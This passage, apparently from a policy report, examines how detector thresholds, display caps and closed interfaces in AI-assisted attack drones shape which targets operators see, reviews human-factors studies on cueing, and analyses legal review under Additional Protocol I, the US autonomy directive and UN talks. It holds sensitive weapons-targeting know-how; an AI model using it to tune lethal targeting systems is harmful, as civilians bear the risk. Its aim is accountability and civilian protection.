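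A cap limits the number of boxes on the display. The default cap of 300 would never matter on the invented road, but a designer might choose a much lower cap to keep a small screen readable. With a cap of five and a threshold of 0.25, the operator would see three army trucks, a van and the ambulance. If two more vans drove up and scored 0.65 each, the third truck would lose its box even though the truck had not changed. Lowering the threshold would not bring the box back. An assessor should test the display in a crowded scene as well as an empty one.

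Ranking removes no boxes, but it affects how fast an operator can reach a target. If the display orders the boxes by score, the ambulance comes fourth on the invented road and the truck standing apart comes eighth. An operator who steps through the boxes with a button would need seven presses to get from the first box to that truck. At half a second per press, this takes 3.5 seconds, during which a drone flying at 28 metres per second covers almost 100 metres. The order reflects how well each object matches the training pictures and is a poor guide to its military importance. If the software highlights the top box or selects it in advance, the ranking starts to resemble a recommendation.

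Designers can also require the detector to find an object in several consecutive frames before its box appears. Suppose the detector finds the truck standing apart in 60% of frames. If frames were independent, it would find the truck in any three given frames 21.6% of the time (0.6³). But it would find the truck in three consecutive frames somewhere within the first ten about 70% of the time, and within the first 30 about 98% of the time. At 30 frames per second, the rule would usually delay the box by less than a second.

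Frames are not independent, however, so the true chance of detecting the truck in all three given frames could be anything from 0 to 60%. If the truck is in plain view for most of the flight and then passes behind trees, the detections come in long runs and the rule hardly matters. If its score hovers around the threshold and its box flickers, it may never be detected in three frames in a row. The rule removes false boxes that appear for a single frame, but it doesn't remove the bus if the bus looks like a truck in every frame.

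The values of these settings can be hard to find. In *Gst-nvinfer default configuration values*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks for the default overlap limit because the documentation gives only an example value, and is told to look in the source code. An assessor should ask for the actual value of every filter and the order in which the software applies them, since a developer may not know the values left at their defaults.

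### Who sets the threshold

The developer has the test data and is usually the only party that can say how a threshold affects recall and precision. But the developer sets the threshold months before an attack, without knowing whether the drone will fly over an empty treeline or a town.

Letting a commander choose the settings leaves the judgment about errors to someone who knows the area and is already responsible for the attack. The commander can decide, for example, that false boxes are more dangerous on a road that civilians use. This only works if the commander knows what each setting does. Medical software offers a model. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a system set to find about 85% of masses with 1.5 false marks per case, and about 98% of calcium deposits with 1.0 false marks per case. A commander could use figures in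 that form, but couldn't judge the error rates from "threshold 0.35" alone.

Operators can see the scene, and giving them control of the threshold is technically easy. A web tool from Ultralytics has a slider that moves it in steps of 0.01. An operator who knows from reconnaissance that there is a fourth truck could lower the threshold until its box appears. But an operator who expects to find a target can keep lowering the threshold until something gets a box, and the shed will eventually get one. Adjusting a slider also takes time. The web tool hides the labels once there are more than ten boxes, so an operator who lowered the threshold to 0.20 on the invented road would see eleven boxes with no labels on the picture.

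The software could also adjust the threshold automatically. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a self-driving car lower it when the picture is poor, to avoid missing pedestrians. An extra box may cause needless braking in a car, but in a weapon it adds something to attack when the operator is least able to check it by eye. A reviewer would also have to assess a range of thresholds instead of one.

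The confidence threshold is probably easiest to review if the commander chooses it before the flight from a few fixed settings that the developer has tested. A slider for the operator is harder to assess because the tests would have to cover its whole range. Whoever controls the threshold, the reviewer should find out whether a unit can change it in the field without telling anyone.

### Showing weak detections faintly

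A display could draw weak detections faintly, instead of hiding them or giving them a full box, and let the operator judge them. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested a similar idea on 90 people, who looked for restaurants of one chain in satellite photographs. Some photographs had no marks, some had red boxes where a neural network's output reached 0.5, and others had a red tint that grew stronger with the network's confidence.

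With the tint, people found 70.7% of the restaurants, compared with 62.8% with boxes and 43.9% with no marks. The tint also did better than boxes for restaurants that scored below 0.5, which a threshold hides. But when there was no restaurant, people took 11.3 seconds to give up with the tint and 9.6 with boxes. In another experiment, where people could give only one answer per photograph, they found 34% with the tint, 29% with boxes and 18% without marks. Both kinds of marking also made them more likely to report a restaurant where there was none.

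The participants were untrained and viewed still photographs with no time limit, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to a drone operator. An extra 1.7 seconds would matter a great deal to someone who has only four seconds. Still, the result suggests that hiding weak detections removes information people can use.

On the invented road, the operator would see six solid boxes and five faint ones. The faint boxes would mark the radar vehicle, the truck standing apart, the armoured vehicle, the bus and the shed. The ambulance would have a solid box because it scored 0.66, so an operator who read solid as "safe to attack" would be badly misled. The people in the experiments could click anywhere in the photograph, but a closed interface might not let the operator select a faint box.

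### What the weapon should log

A recording of the screen can't show which detections the software threw away. To reconstruct the operator's choice, an investigator needs:

- the version of the detector, its class list and any classes typed as phrases
- the value of every filter, with the time of each change and the person who made it
- every detection before filtering, with its box, label and score, and the filter that removed it
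- the boxes on the screen at each moment, including their order and any highlighting
- the frames that the software skipped or dropped
- what the operator selected or tried to select, and when

Ordinary software may not keep any of this. Ultralytics doesn't save detections or scores by default, and its detector drops anything below the threshold before it returns a result. A developer who wants the discarded detections has to run the detector with a very low threshold and apply the display's threshold afterwards. This is feasible, since the fire study saved every box scoring at least 0.001, up to 100 per image, and did all its later analysis on those boxes.

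The amount of data is modest. Each detection is six numbers, or 24 bytes in a common format, so even 300 detections per frame at 30 frames per second come to about 260 megabytes for a 20-minute flight. The harder problem is that an attack drone usually destroys its memory when it hits. The drone could send a shortened log over the video link while the link lasts, perhaps with only the ten strongest discarded detections per frame.

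If no log survives, an investigator can run the same version of the detector on the recorded video. This is less reliable than a log because the video that reached the ground may be noisier than what the onboard computer processed, which could move scores near the threshold to the other side of it.

The discarded detections help establish who was responsible for limiting the operator's choice. If the log shows the truck standing apart from other objects, with a score of 0.38 and a threshold of 0.50, the detector found the truck but the threshold hid it, so the investigator should ask who set the threshold and why. If the log has no detection of the truck, the cause is more likely the training data or the view from the drone.

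## Measuring what operators miss when the machine draws the boxes

A log can record which detections the software discarded, but not whether the operator noticed the objects anyway. The operator sees the full video, including the fourth army truck, even if it has no box. Noticing the truck is useful even with a closed interface, because the operator can hold off and ask for another weapon. Noticing a family beside a truck matters just as much.

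An assessor therefore needs to know whether boxes make people overlook things without boxes. Most of the experiments suggest they do, although one with soldiers found no such effect. Other experiments found that people get better results when they can choose only from a machine-made set, which seems to favour closed interfaces.

### Marked tanks and an unmarked bomb

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) asked eight army personnel and eight civilians to scout hilly terrain projected on the walls around them. Each scene contained a tank, a soldier or a land mine. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and became a lock-on mark when the object came into view. The soldiers in the scenes never had a mark.

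One scene in ten also contained a nuclear device near the tank or soldier. The device was never marked, but it stood out from the background more than the other objects did, and participants knew that reporting it took priority. They found it 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier and 53% when it was near a marked tank. Marking did help participants find mines much faster, but they found marked and unmarked mines about equally often.

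The experiment was small, and a tank may draw the eye more than a soldier does even without a mark. Each scene also ended once the participant reported one object, so part of the gap may come from stopping early. A participant led straight to the tank by the arrow could report it and look no further, while the slower search for a soldier left more time to come across the device. This makes little difference for a drone operator, because locking onto a target usually ends the search too.

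*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a later doctoral thesis, similarly reports that useful cues drew attention to themselves and impaired the search for uncued targets. The result held when the task moved to virtual reality in the last of the thesis's three experiments.

Researchers have studied what happens in breast cancer screening when the software fails to mark something. According to *The message matters*, people miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly. When it leaves a cancer unmarked or marks the wrong area, they miss more than they would without the software.

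*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* distinguishes two ways this can happen. A mark can draw a person's search away from the area containing the cancer, so they never see it. It can also affect how they judge a cancer they do see. In one experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer they had found for a harmless mass when the software's mark was wrong, though this didn't happen in every experiment from the same laboratory. Mammograms are still images, so these effects may be larger or smaller in drone video.

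### Soldiers who still saw the civilian

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). Forty active-duty soldiers guarded an entry point in virtual reality. They had to decide from camouflage whether an approaching figure in uniform was friendly or an enemy, and report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each soldier did the task with yellow boxes around figures, with a soft glow around the same figures, and with no marks.

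The soldiers reported the civilian 87.5% of the time overall, and boxes made no significant difference. Each condition had roughly 670 trials after exclusions, so a drop of 19 percentage points, as in the 1998 experiment, would almost certainly have shown up.

But the civilian was easy to find. It appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of four windows, and kept moving. The paper suggests this made the task predictable. The software also put false boxes on three or four passers-by at a time, so the soldiers may have learned not to rely on it. The nuclear device appeared in only one scene in ten, and its rarity may explain why the results differed. An operator who has flown 50 missions over empty treelines may be less likely to keep looking for civilians than one who sees them near most targets.

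The soft glow did worse than the boxes in one respect. When the civilian appeared while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, soldiers with the glow reported the civilian 81% of the time, compared with 90% when the civilian's appearance didn't depend on where they were looking. They also found the glow more frustrating than no marks. Kneusel and Mozer got better results with a soft tint, but they used still photographs, so a designer who plans to draw weak detections faintly should test the idea on moving video.

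### Searching before the boxes appear

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested a possible remedy. In one condition, people searched mammograms with the software's marks already showing. In another, they searched and answered without the marks, then saw them and could change their answer. Searching first reduced missed cancers overall without increasing false alarms. When the software was right, however, people who searched first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start. Letting people decide whether to look at the marks worked less well than always showing them after the search.

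A drone could do the same by showing a few seconds of plain video before it draws any boxes. This would suit a quadcopter, which can hover. But a drone flying at 28 metres per second would cover 140 metres in five seconds, and from a kilometre away the operator might not recognise anything without the boxes.

Plain video may also help when the detector fails completely. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that look for people from the air. Each found more than 74% of the people in clear images, but none found anyone when the exposure fell by 4.5 stops, which leaves about 4% of the light. The operator then sees no boxes, just as if nobody were there. AegisBench didn't test operators, and a very dark picture might itself make them suspicious. It still sensibly recommends telling operators in which conditions the detector fails and having the software recognise those conditions during the flight.

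### Better results from a restricted choice

The evidence for restricting people's choices comes mainly from a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people to name the object in distorted photographs, with 16 possible answers such as truck, boat and dog. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and an image classifier 84.8%. The experiment used the classifier to shorten the list of answers.

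The method is called conformal prediction. It starts with photographs whose correct answers are known, in this case 120 of them, and gives each one a score:

score = 1 − the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer

A high score means the classifier did badly. To include the correct answer about 95% of the time, the software uses the 115th lowest of the 120 scores as its cut-off. If that score is 0.93, the set for a new photograph contains every answer that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.07. If it gives truck 0.55, car 0.25, boat 0.12 and everything else less than 0.07, the person chooses among truck, car and boat.

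The guarantee uses the same ranking argument as the fire detectors' miss rate. If the new photograph is like the 120, the chance that the set contains its correct answer is 115/121, or about 95%. This is an average over many groups of 120 photographs. With any one group, the true chance would usually be between 90% and 98%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore use a stricter form of the guarantee, which gives the number of photographs needed to keep the chance within a chosen margin.

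For someone who has to answer from the set,

P(correct) = P(correct answer in set) × P(person picks it, if in set)

At 95% coverage, the set contains the correct answer 95% of the time, so people beat their unaided accuracy of 76% if they choose correctly more than 80% of the time when the answer is in the set. A shorter list makes this easier. If the set contained the correct answer only 70% of the time, restricting people to it could not help them, because even perfect choices would give 70% accuracy.

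Some participants had to answer from the set, while others could also choose "Other" and give any answer. Those restricted to the set did better across the whole useful range of settings. Participants who could choose "Other" found a correct answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the correct one was in the set. This comparison slightly overstates the harm of allowing "Other", because some of those wrong answers came from within the set, and the restriction would not have prevented them.

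Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended the idea to a game in which each choice affects the next. A fire spreads across a map of 100 squares, and at each step the player puts out one burning square. An AI trained on the game scores every burning square from 0 to 1. The player can select only squares whose score, after a small random boost, comes within a set distance of the best:

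score + boost ≥ best score − ε

When ε is 1, the player can choose any burning square. When it is near 0, the player can choose little besides the square the AI ranks highest. The software dims the squares the player can't select but leaves them visible. The selectable squares are not guaranteed to include the best move. A good ε was instead found by testing many values with 1,600 people, and values around 0.1 worked best.

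At the best setting, players with restricted choices did 29.65% better than unrestricted players and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The game's score is roughly the number of squares that catch fire, so restriction saved about 30% of the squares that unrestricted players lost. The AI alone would have saved about 28%, so most of the gain came from the AI, and the better score isn't evidence that the choice became more human. The unrestricted players had no help from the AI, and the study didn't include players who saw its advice and were free to ignore it.

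### Whether the two kinds of experiment conflict

The studies all find that people do better when the machine has marked or listed the right thing. They seem to differ on what people do when it hasn't. In the experiments with marks, people search too little outside the marks, while in the photograph task, people who could choose outside the listed set gained too little from doing so to offset their other errors.

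Both findings can be true because the tasks were different. In the photograph task, participants only had to name the one object in front of them. In the fire game, the map showed every burning square. Nobody in either experiment had to search for an object the machine had missed, so neither experiment can show whether boxes stop an operator from noticing one.

The photograph experiment also relies on conditions that a battlefield may not meet. Its 16 answers covered every photograph, but the detector's list may have no class for a radar vehicle. Each photograph had exactly one correct answer, while the invented road has six military objectives and another road may have none. If there are none, the best decision in a closed interface is to decline every box, an option that neither experiment tested.

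The guarantee also holds only if new images resemble those used to set the cut-off. One based on the Croatian rescue drone's July images, for example, would not have applied to its October flights. Even when conditions stay the same, the 95% is an average, as with the fire detectors, so coverage could be far lower for a rare vehicle.

Conformal prediction also has a safeguard that a closed interface lacks. When no answer reaches the cut-off, the set is empty and certain to be wrong, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose from all 16 answers. When the detector in a closed interface draws no boxes, the operator has nothing to select. The software can't treat this as an error, because there may really be nothing there.

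An assessor can work out when restriction would help. Let *r* be the share of objectives the detector boxes, *a* the share of boxed objectives that operators correctly select with a closed interface, *b* the same share with an open one, and *m* the share of unboxed objectives they manage to mark by hand. The closed interface reaches more objectives if

*r* × *a* > *r* × *b* + (1 − *r*) × *m*, which means *r* > *m* / (*m* + *a* − *b*) when *a* is greater than *b*

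Suppose letting operators mark other things lowers their correct selection of boxed objectives from 95% to 90%. If they can mark 70% of unboxed objectives by hand, as in the invented test with unlimited time, the closed interface is better only when the detector boxes more than 93% of objectives. Near the jammer, where operators mark only 7% of unboxed objectives, the closed interface is better when the detector boxes more than 58%.

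The formula does not account for harm to civilians. Accuracy in the photograph task counts every wrong answer equally, although selecting an ambulance is far worse than missing a truck. The assessor should count how many civilian objects operators wrongly select with each design before choosing between them.

### The three-condition operator test

The manual-marking test tells operators which object to engage. To find out what they overlook, the assessor has to let them search for themselves. Operators watch recorded flights in three versions:

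- no boxes
- a box around every object that matters
- the same boxes, except that one object has none

The object under test is the same in each version, so if operators miss it more often in the third version than in the first, the boxes around other objects have made it harder to notice. The second version shows how much a box around it would have helped.

Graybeal, a psychologist at a US Army research centre, used a similar design to have soldiers search scenes with accurate cues, with cues slightly off target and with no cues. Cues helped a great deal, but errors in their position reduced the benefit. An assessor should therefore also test boxes that lag behind a moving vehicle. Assessors can also use real drone images from a war zone. Norwegian People's Aid's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* compared manual and AI-assisted analysis of such images during the organisation's search for mined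 land in Ukraine, including in a six-week study in 2025.

Comparing boxed and unboxed objects in ordinary footage doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes, because objects that are hard for a detector are often hard for people too. In *Psych-Occlusion* (2024), unaided searchers viewing aerial images did worse as the people they were looking for became more distant or more hidden. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which covered 315 cancers, readers were much more likely to call a patient back when the software had marked something, perhaps partly because it marked the more obvious cancers. Showing the same video with and without the box around a truck avoids this problem. The assessor should also include objects the detector really misses, since a truck in plain view isn't a typical miss.

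Each operator should see a scene only once, because someone who spotted the family in one version would look for it in the next. The assessor can rotate the versions among operators. Operators also need a way to report what they notice without selecting it, such as by pressing a button or speaking. Otherwise, a closed interface will make it look as if they missed everything without a box. The video and the time limit should be as realistic as in the manual-marking test.

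The objects under test should be as rare as they would be in use, so the test has to be long. Reliably detecting a fall from 72% to 53% in the share of objects operators find takes about 100 showings per condition, if the showings are independent. If the object appears in one scene out of ten, each condition needs about 1,000 scenes, or 25 for each of 40 operators. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 700 showings per condition, so a small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the boxes are harmless.

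The pattern of omitted boxes also matters. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave 28 soldiers a detector that was more likely to find one identity than another, so a box also hinted at who the person was. If a weapon's detector boxes army trucks more often than civilian ones, its operators may learn to treat a missing box as a sign that a truck is civilian. A test that omits boxes at random would not show this effect.

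False boxes may also affect what people notice. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) added false highlights to the same railway images it had used for missed people, so the number of errors and the kind of scene did not change. An assessor can do this in an extra version of the test.

In these invented results, each object appears 100 times in each version.

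| Times operators missed the object | No boxes | Every object boxed | Its box left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck standing apart | 30 | 8 | 48 |
| Family beside another truck | 35 | 15 | 41 |

A box prevents 22 misses of the army truck, and leaving it out while others remain causes 18. Whether boxes help overall depends on how often the detector finds the truck:

misses with boxes = recall × 8 + (1 − recall) × 48

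With a recall of 84%, operators would miss the truck about 14 times in 100, compared with 30 without boxes. With a recall of 30%, as in the earlier example with snow, they would miss it 36 times in 100 and would be better off with plain video. The miss rates with and without boxes are equal at a recall of 45%. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cites earlier analyses estimating that automated aids start to help at about 70% reliability. Monfort warns that this figure pools very different studies, so an assessor should measure the threshold for the system under review.

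If the detector's class list contains only vehicles, it never draws a box around a person, so only the first and last columns apply to the family. Operators would then miss the family 41 times with boxes on the screen and 35 times without, even though the boxes help them find the truck.

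## Checking whether the operator can still meet the duties of the law of war

The law of war requires people to do what is feasible, so an operator who overlooks a family beside a truck has not necessarily broken it. A reviewer must determine what the operator could have checked and what others could have arranged differently before the flight. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as customary law and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

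### Verifying a target that the software proposed

Article 57(2)(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations.

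An operator who picks a box is deciding on an attack, so the duty to verify applies to them. Reading the label "van" on the ambulance's box doesn't meet that duty. In its 1987 commentary on the treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that people who plan or decide on attacks rely on information from others, but adds that this doesn't reduce their responsibility and that even slight doubt obliges them to seek more information. The same applies when an operator relies on a detector's label. If the picture is too poor to tell a van from an ambulance, the operator has to get closer, ask the reconnaissance crew or wait.

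The pilot of an FPV drone approaching a jammer may have no time for any of that. But the commander usually knows this before launch and can send a drone that can hover or have someone check the road first. The operator's lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for the commander.

An operator with a closed interface can still check a boxed object and decline to attack it, but may neglect its surroundings. Article 57 also forbids attacks that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and nobody can judge that without noticing the people near the target, whether or not the detector has boxed them. If the three-condition test shows that boxes make operators miss more bystanders, the commander has to consider precautions such as showing a few seconds of video without boxes or having a second person watch the screen.

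Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a drone flying at 28 metres per second loses its link 300 metres from the target, the operator cannot call it off during the last 11 seconds or so before impact. Someone running at three metres per second could cover about 30 metres in that time and reach the target. The operator can't be blamed for failing to stop a drone that no longer receives commands, but the commander could foresee the loss of control. An assessor should record the distance from the target at which the operator can no longer break off the attack, and whether the software can do so by itself.

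### Choosing the truck that endangers fewer civilians

Article 57(3) applies "when a choice is possible" between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage. The attacker must then select the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. An air force that wants to stop trains, for example, should bomb the line in open country if that works as well as bombing the station in a town.

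Attacking any of the four army trucks on the invented road would probably give a similar military advantage, though an operator can rarely see what a truck is carrying. If the three trucks beside the civilian vehicles held ammunition and the fourth were empty, the rule would not require the operator to attack the fourth instead. The radar vehicle is probably a more valuable target than any truck, so it falls outside the comparison.

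Suppose the trucks are alike. With the threshold at 0.50 and a closed interface, the detector draws no box around the truck standing apart, so the operator attacks one of the three beside the civilian vehicles. Whether anyone has broken the rule depends on whose choice of target the rule applies to.

The operator can argue that no choice was possible, because the controls offered no way to select the fourth truck. The United States takes a similarly narrow view of the rule, according to the ICRC's study of customary law. It regards the duty as less than absolute because it applies only when a choice is possible, subject to completing the mission and to acceptable risk. Every weapon also limits its user's choices. Nobody blames a gunner for failing to hit something out of range, and the treaty doesn't require an army to buy the most flexible weapon available.

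This argument is a stronger defence for the operator than for the operator's side. Paragraph 2 of Article 57 specifies who must act, but paragraph 3 does not, which suggests that paragraph 3 binds the attacking force as a whole. Before the operator looked at the screen, the commander had removed the fourth truck from the options by sending a drone with this threshold to a road that civilians use. If a restriction that the attacker created counted as making a choice impossible, an army could escape the duty by fielding weapons with fewer options.

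Two differences also weaken the comparison with the gunner. A commander knows a gun's range and can plan around it, but when the detector's filter keeps three trucks and drops a fourth that looks much the same, the unit may not know why. A gun's range is also fixed, whereas someone with access to the settings could change the detector's threshold before take-off.

The case against the commander is the better one if the commander knew, or should have known, that the drone often hides such trucks, and if the commander had an alternative, such as another threshold, a mode for marking targets by hand, or a second drone. Article 57(2)(a) supports this case better than paragraph 3 does, since choosing a threshold is plausibly part of choosing the means and methods of attack. If the developer fixed the threshold and told nobody what it hid, the fault lies with the state that accepted the weapon.

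A commander may also have a good reason for 0.50. At 0.25 the truck standing apart gets a box, but so does the bus, with the label "truck". Suppose a strike on a truck beside the civilian vehicles harms one civilian on average, a strike on the truck standing apart harms none and a strike on the bus harms 20. At 0.50 every strike hits one of the three nearer trucks, so the expected harm is one civilian. At 0.25, suppose operators pick the truck standing apart 80% of the time and the bus with probability *p*, and otherwise pick a nearer truck. Then

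expected harm = (0.20 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 20 = 0.20 + 19*p*

This is less than one civilian if *p* is below about 4%. If operators in a realistic test picked the bus in 8% of strikes, the commander was right to keep the higher threshold, even though it hid the safest target. If they picked it in 1%, the higher threshold is hard to defend. A commander who never asked for the figure cannot use it to justify the threshold.

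An investigator should therefore find out whether anyone on the attacking side knew about the fourth truck, for instance from reconnaissance video, whether the unit could change the threshold, and what else it could have used that day.

### Sparing people who are out of combat

Article 41 forbids attacks on people who are out of combat, including those in the enemy's power, those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and those too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone the attacker recognises as out of combat, or should recognise as such "in the circumstances".

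The label "person" shows none of this, so a wounded soldier is as easy to select as one who is firing.

The words "in the circumstances" are hard to apply when the picture is bad. If the circumstances include the camera, an operator with a poor camera has a duty to recognise less, and an army could reduce that duty further by buying worse cameras. A sensible answer is to judge the operator by the picture on the screen, and to judge the commander and the reviewing state by whether anyone should have relied on so poor a picture to attack people.

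Soldiers may also surrender after the drone has locked on. To test whether the operator notices in time to break off, a test officer can use an unarmed drone or a simulator and have a figure raise its hands or fall at different distances. Some runs should include a wounded figure beside the selected one, to see whether the tracker switches from one to the other.

If operators can't reliably break off an attack, a reviewer could approve the drone only for use against vehicles. Deleting "person" from the detector's class list would enforce that limit, but would also remove the boxes that warn operators of bystanders. Keeping the boxes around people but making them impossible to select would be safer. The tracker could still drift from a vehicle to a person, so the test remains necessary.

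### What a legal review should ask

Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC commentary, the state should judge the weapon by its normal, expected use. A detector that works well over an empty treeline may be unsuitable for a town, so a reviewer will often have to approve a drone only for certain places and targets.

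For a drone with a closed interface, the reviewer needs the class list, the test results and the filter settings, and should also ask which lawful targets the drone will tend not to show the operator. Developers have little reason to volunteer that last piece of information, because failing to attack a lawful target breaks no rule. But when the drone doesn't show a lawful target, such as the truck standing apart, civilians near the other targets can be in more danger.

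Updates are harder to handle because developers retrain detectors often, and a full legal review of each version could take longer than the version stays in use. The US Defense Department's policy on weapons with autonomous functions, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data. It also requires a legal review when the department intends to modify such a weapon, but it doesn't specify whether retraining a detector on recent video counts as a modification.

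A reviewer can deal with this by deciding in advance which changes need a new review. One possible scheme looks like this:

| Change | What it may do to the operator's choice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New class, or a typed phrase nobody has tested | Adds a new kind of target | New legal review |
| Open interface becomes closed | Hides whatever the detector misses | New legal review |
| Threshold moves within the tested range | Adds or removes boxes by a known amount | Record who changed it and when |
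| Threshold moves outside the tested range | Adds or removes boxes by an unknown amount | Test, then review |
| Retrained detector, same classes | May improve in one condition and worsen in another | Repeat the tests; review if any condition falls below an agreed limit |

Under a stricter rule in the directive, autonomous weapons that need senior approval must get new approval if their algorithms, intended targets or operating environments differ substantially from what the officials approved. Whether a drone with a closed interface falls under this rule depends on what the directive means by "selecting" a target.

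### Whether picking a box is selection under the US directive

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Most autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

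Picking a box from a filtered set almost certainly satisfies this wording. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find and identify potential targets and cue them to the operator, provided that "operator control is retained over the decision to select" them. A detector that draws boxes reasonably fits that description. The definition also restricts only what the weapon may engage. A weapon with a closed interface and a reliable lock engages only what the operator picked, and the directive doesn't require that the operator be able to pick everything in view.

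The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". The detector doesn't select targets in this sense, because it identifies them as possible targets and only the operator's pick marks one for attack. As the legal scholar Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person, so the software's own choice can't count as the operator's.

Some designs fit the definition less well. If the operator marks the radar vehicle and the software moves the mark to the ambulance, the drone attacks something no operator selected. A single malfunction wouldn't change the weapon's category, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. But if the developer designed the software to move marks this way, the weapon is arguably intended to choose the final object itself.

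An operator can also select a group. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class or type of vehicle does not. An operator who tells the drone to attack trucks has therefore not made a selection, but one who selects the four trucks on the road as a group has, and the drone may then choose among them. With the threshold at 0.50, it would choose from the three trucks beside the civilian vehicles, and no operator could decide to hold off. The filter could do more harm here than in a closed interface, even though the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous.

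Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the Pentagon's directive leaves it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A detector with the single class "tank" couldn't tell those tanks from any others nearby.

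The directive requires even a semi-autonomous weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and give them clear feedback on the system's status. A reviewer could reasonably argue that operators lack this feedback if they don't know that a filter is hiding trucks. But the directive doesn't mention discarded detections, so a developer could just as reasonably reply that the display meets the requirement.

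This wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated by 3 September 2026 and reviewed every year after that. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so a reviewer still has to work from the 2023 text.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that any new definition should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This change might bring a detector's class list and threshold under review even when a person makes the final choice. Congress has instead concentrated on autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision on notification of waivers of the directive, which also covers legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. A drone the department classes as semi-autonomous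 would probably fall outside it.

### The UN draft and the November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Earlier drafts from its expert group described weapons that "identify and/or select" and engage targets without human intervention. Because of the "or", this description could have covered a drone with a closed interface even though a person selects the target, since the drone identifies vehicles and flies the last stretch on its own. A state that wanted to exclude such drones from this description could have argued that the operator's selection is itself a human intervention.

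The *Rolling text* of December 2025, a draft by the expert group GGE on LAWS, instead describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, this requires software to do all three, so a drone falls outside the description if an operator selects its target. According to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the chair had put "identify" back beside "select and engage" and added a paragraph to address concerns that this would narrow the description. The concern is understandable, because if people had identified ten tanks in reconnaissance photographs and a drone then chose which one to hit, its makers could argue that the drone hadn't identified the target.

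In 2026 the group also discussed when a human counts as having chosen several targets at once. According to a UN transcript, it proceeded on the understanding that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. On that understanding, a commander who approves the class "truck" has not chosen a target if the system then works out which trucks to attack. This matches the US directive.

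The boxes on a screen aren't a group determined by the operator, because the software put them together. A closed interface falls outside the UN description because the operator picks one box. If the display had a button that approved every box at once, it would be doubtful whether the operator had determined the group.

The UN talks and the US directive seem to classify drones with more than one mode differently. The same transcript indicates that a system with the described capability falls within the UN description whenever someone uses the system. The Azov unit's drones can attack on their own, but the unit's policy is to leave the decision to the operator. They would probably still count as autonomous under the UN description. Under the directive, that would depend on whether anyone intends to use the autonomous mode.

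The wording was disputed until the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further suggestions dated 31 August 2026 from the chair on this paragraph. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to another UN transcript.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November and ran into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Midway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty. But the conference works by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames the United States as well for weakening the text. In the end, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus,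 an instrument" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

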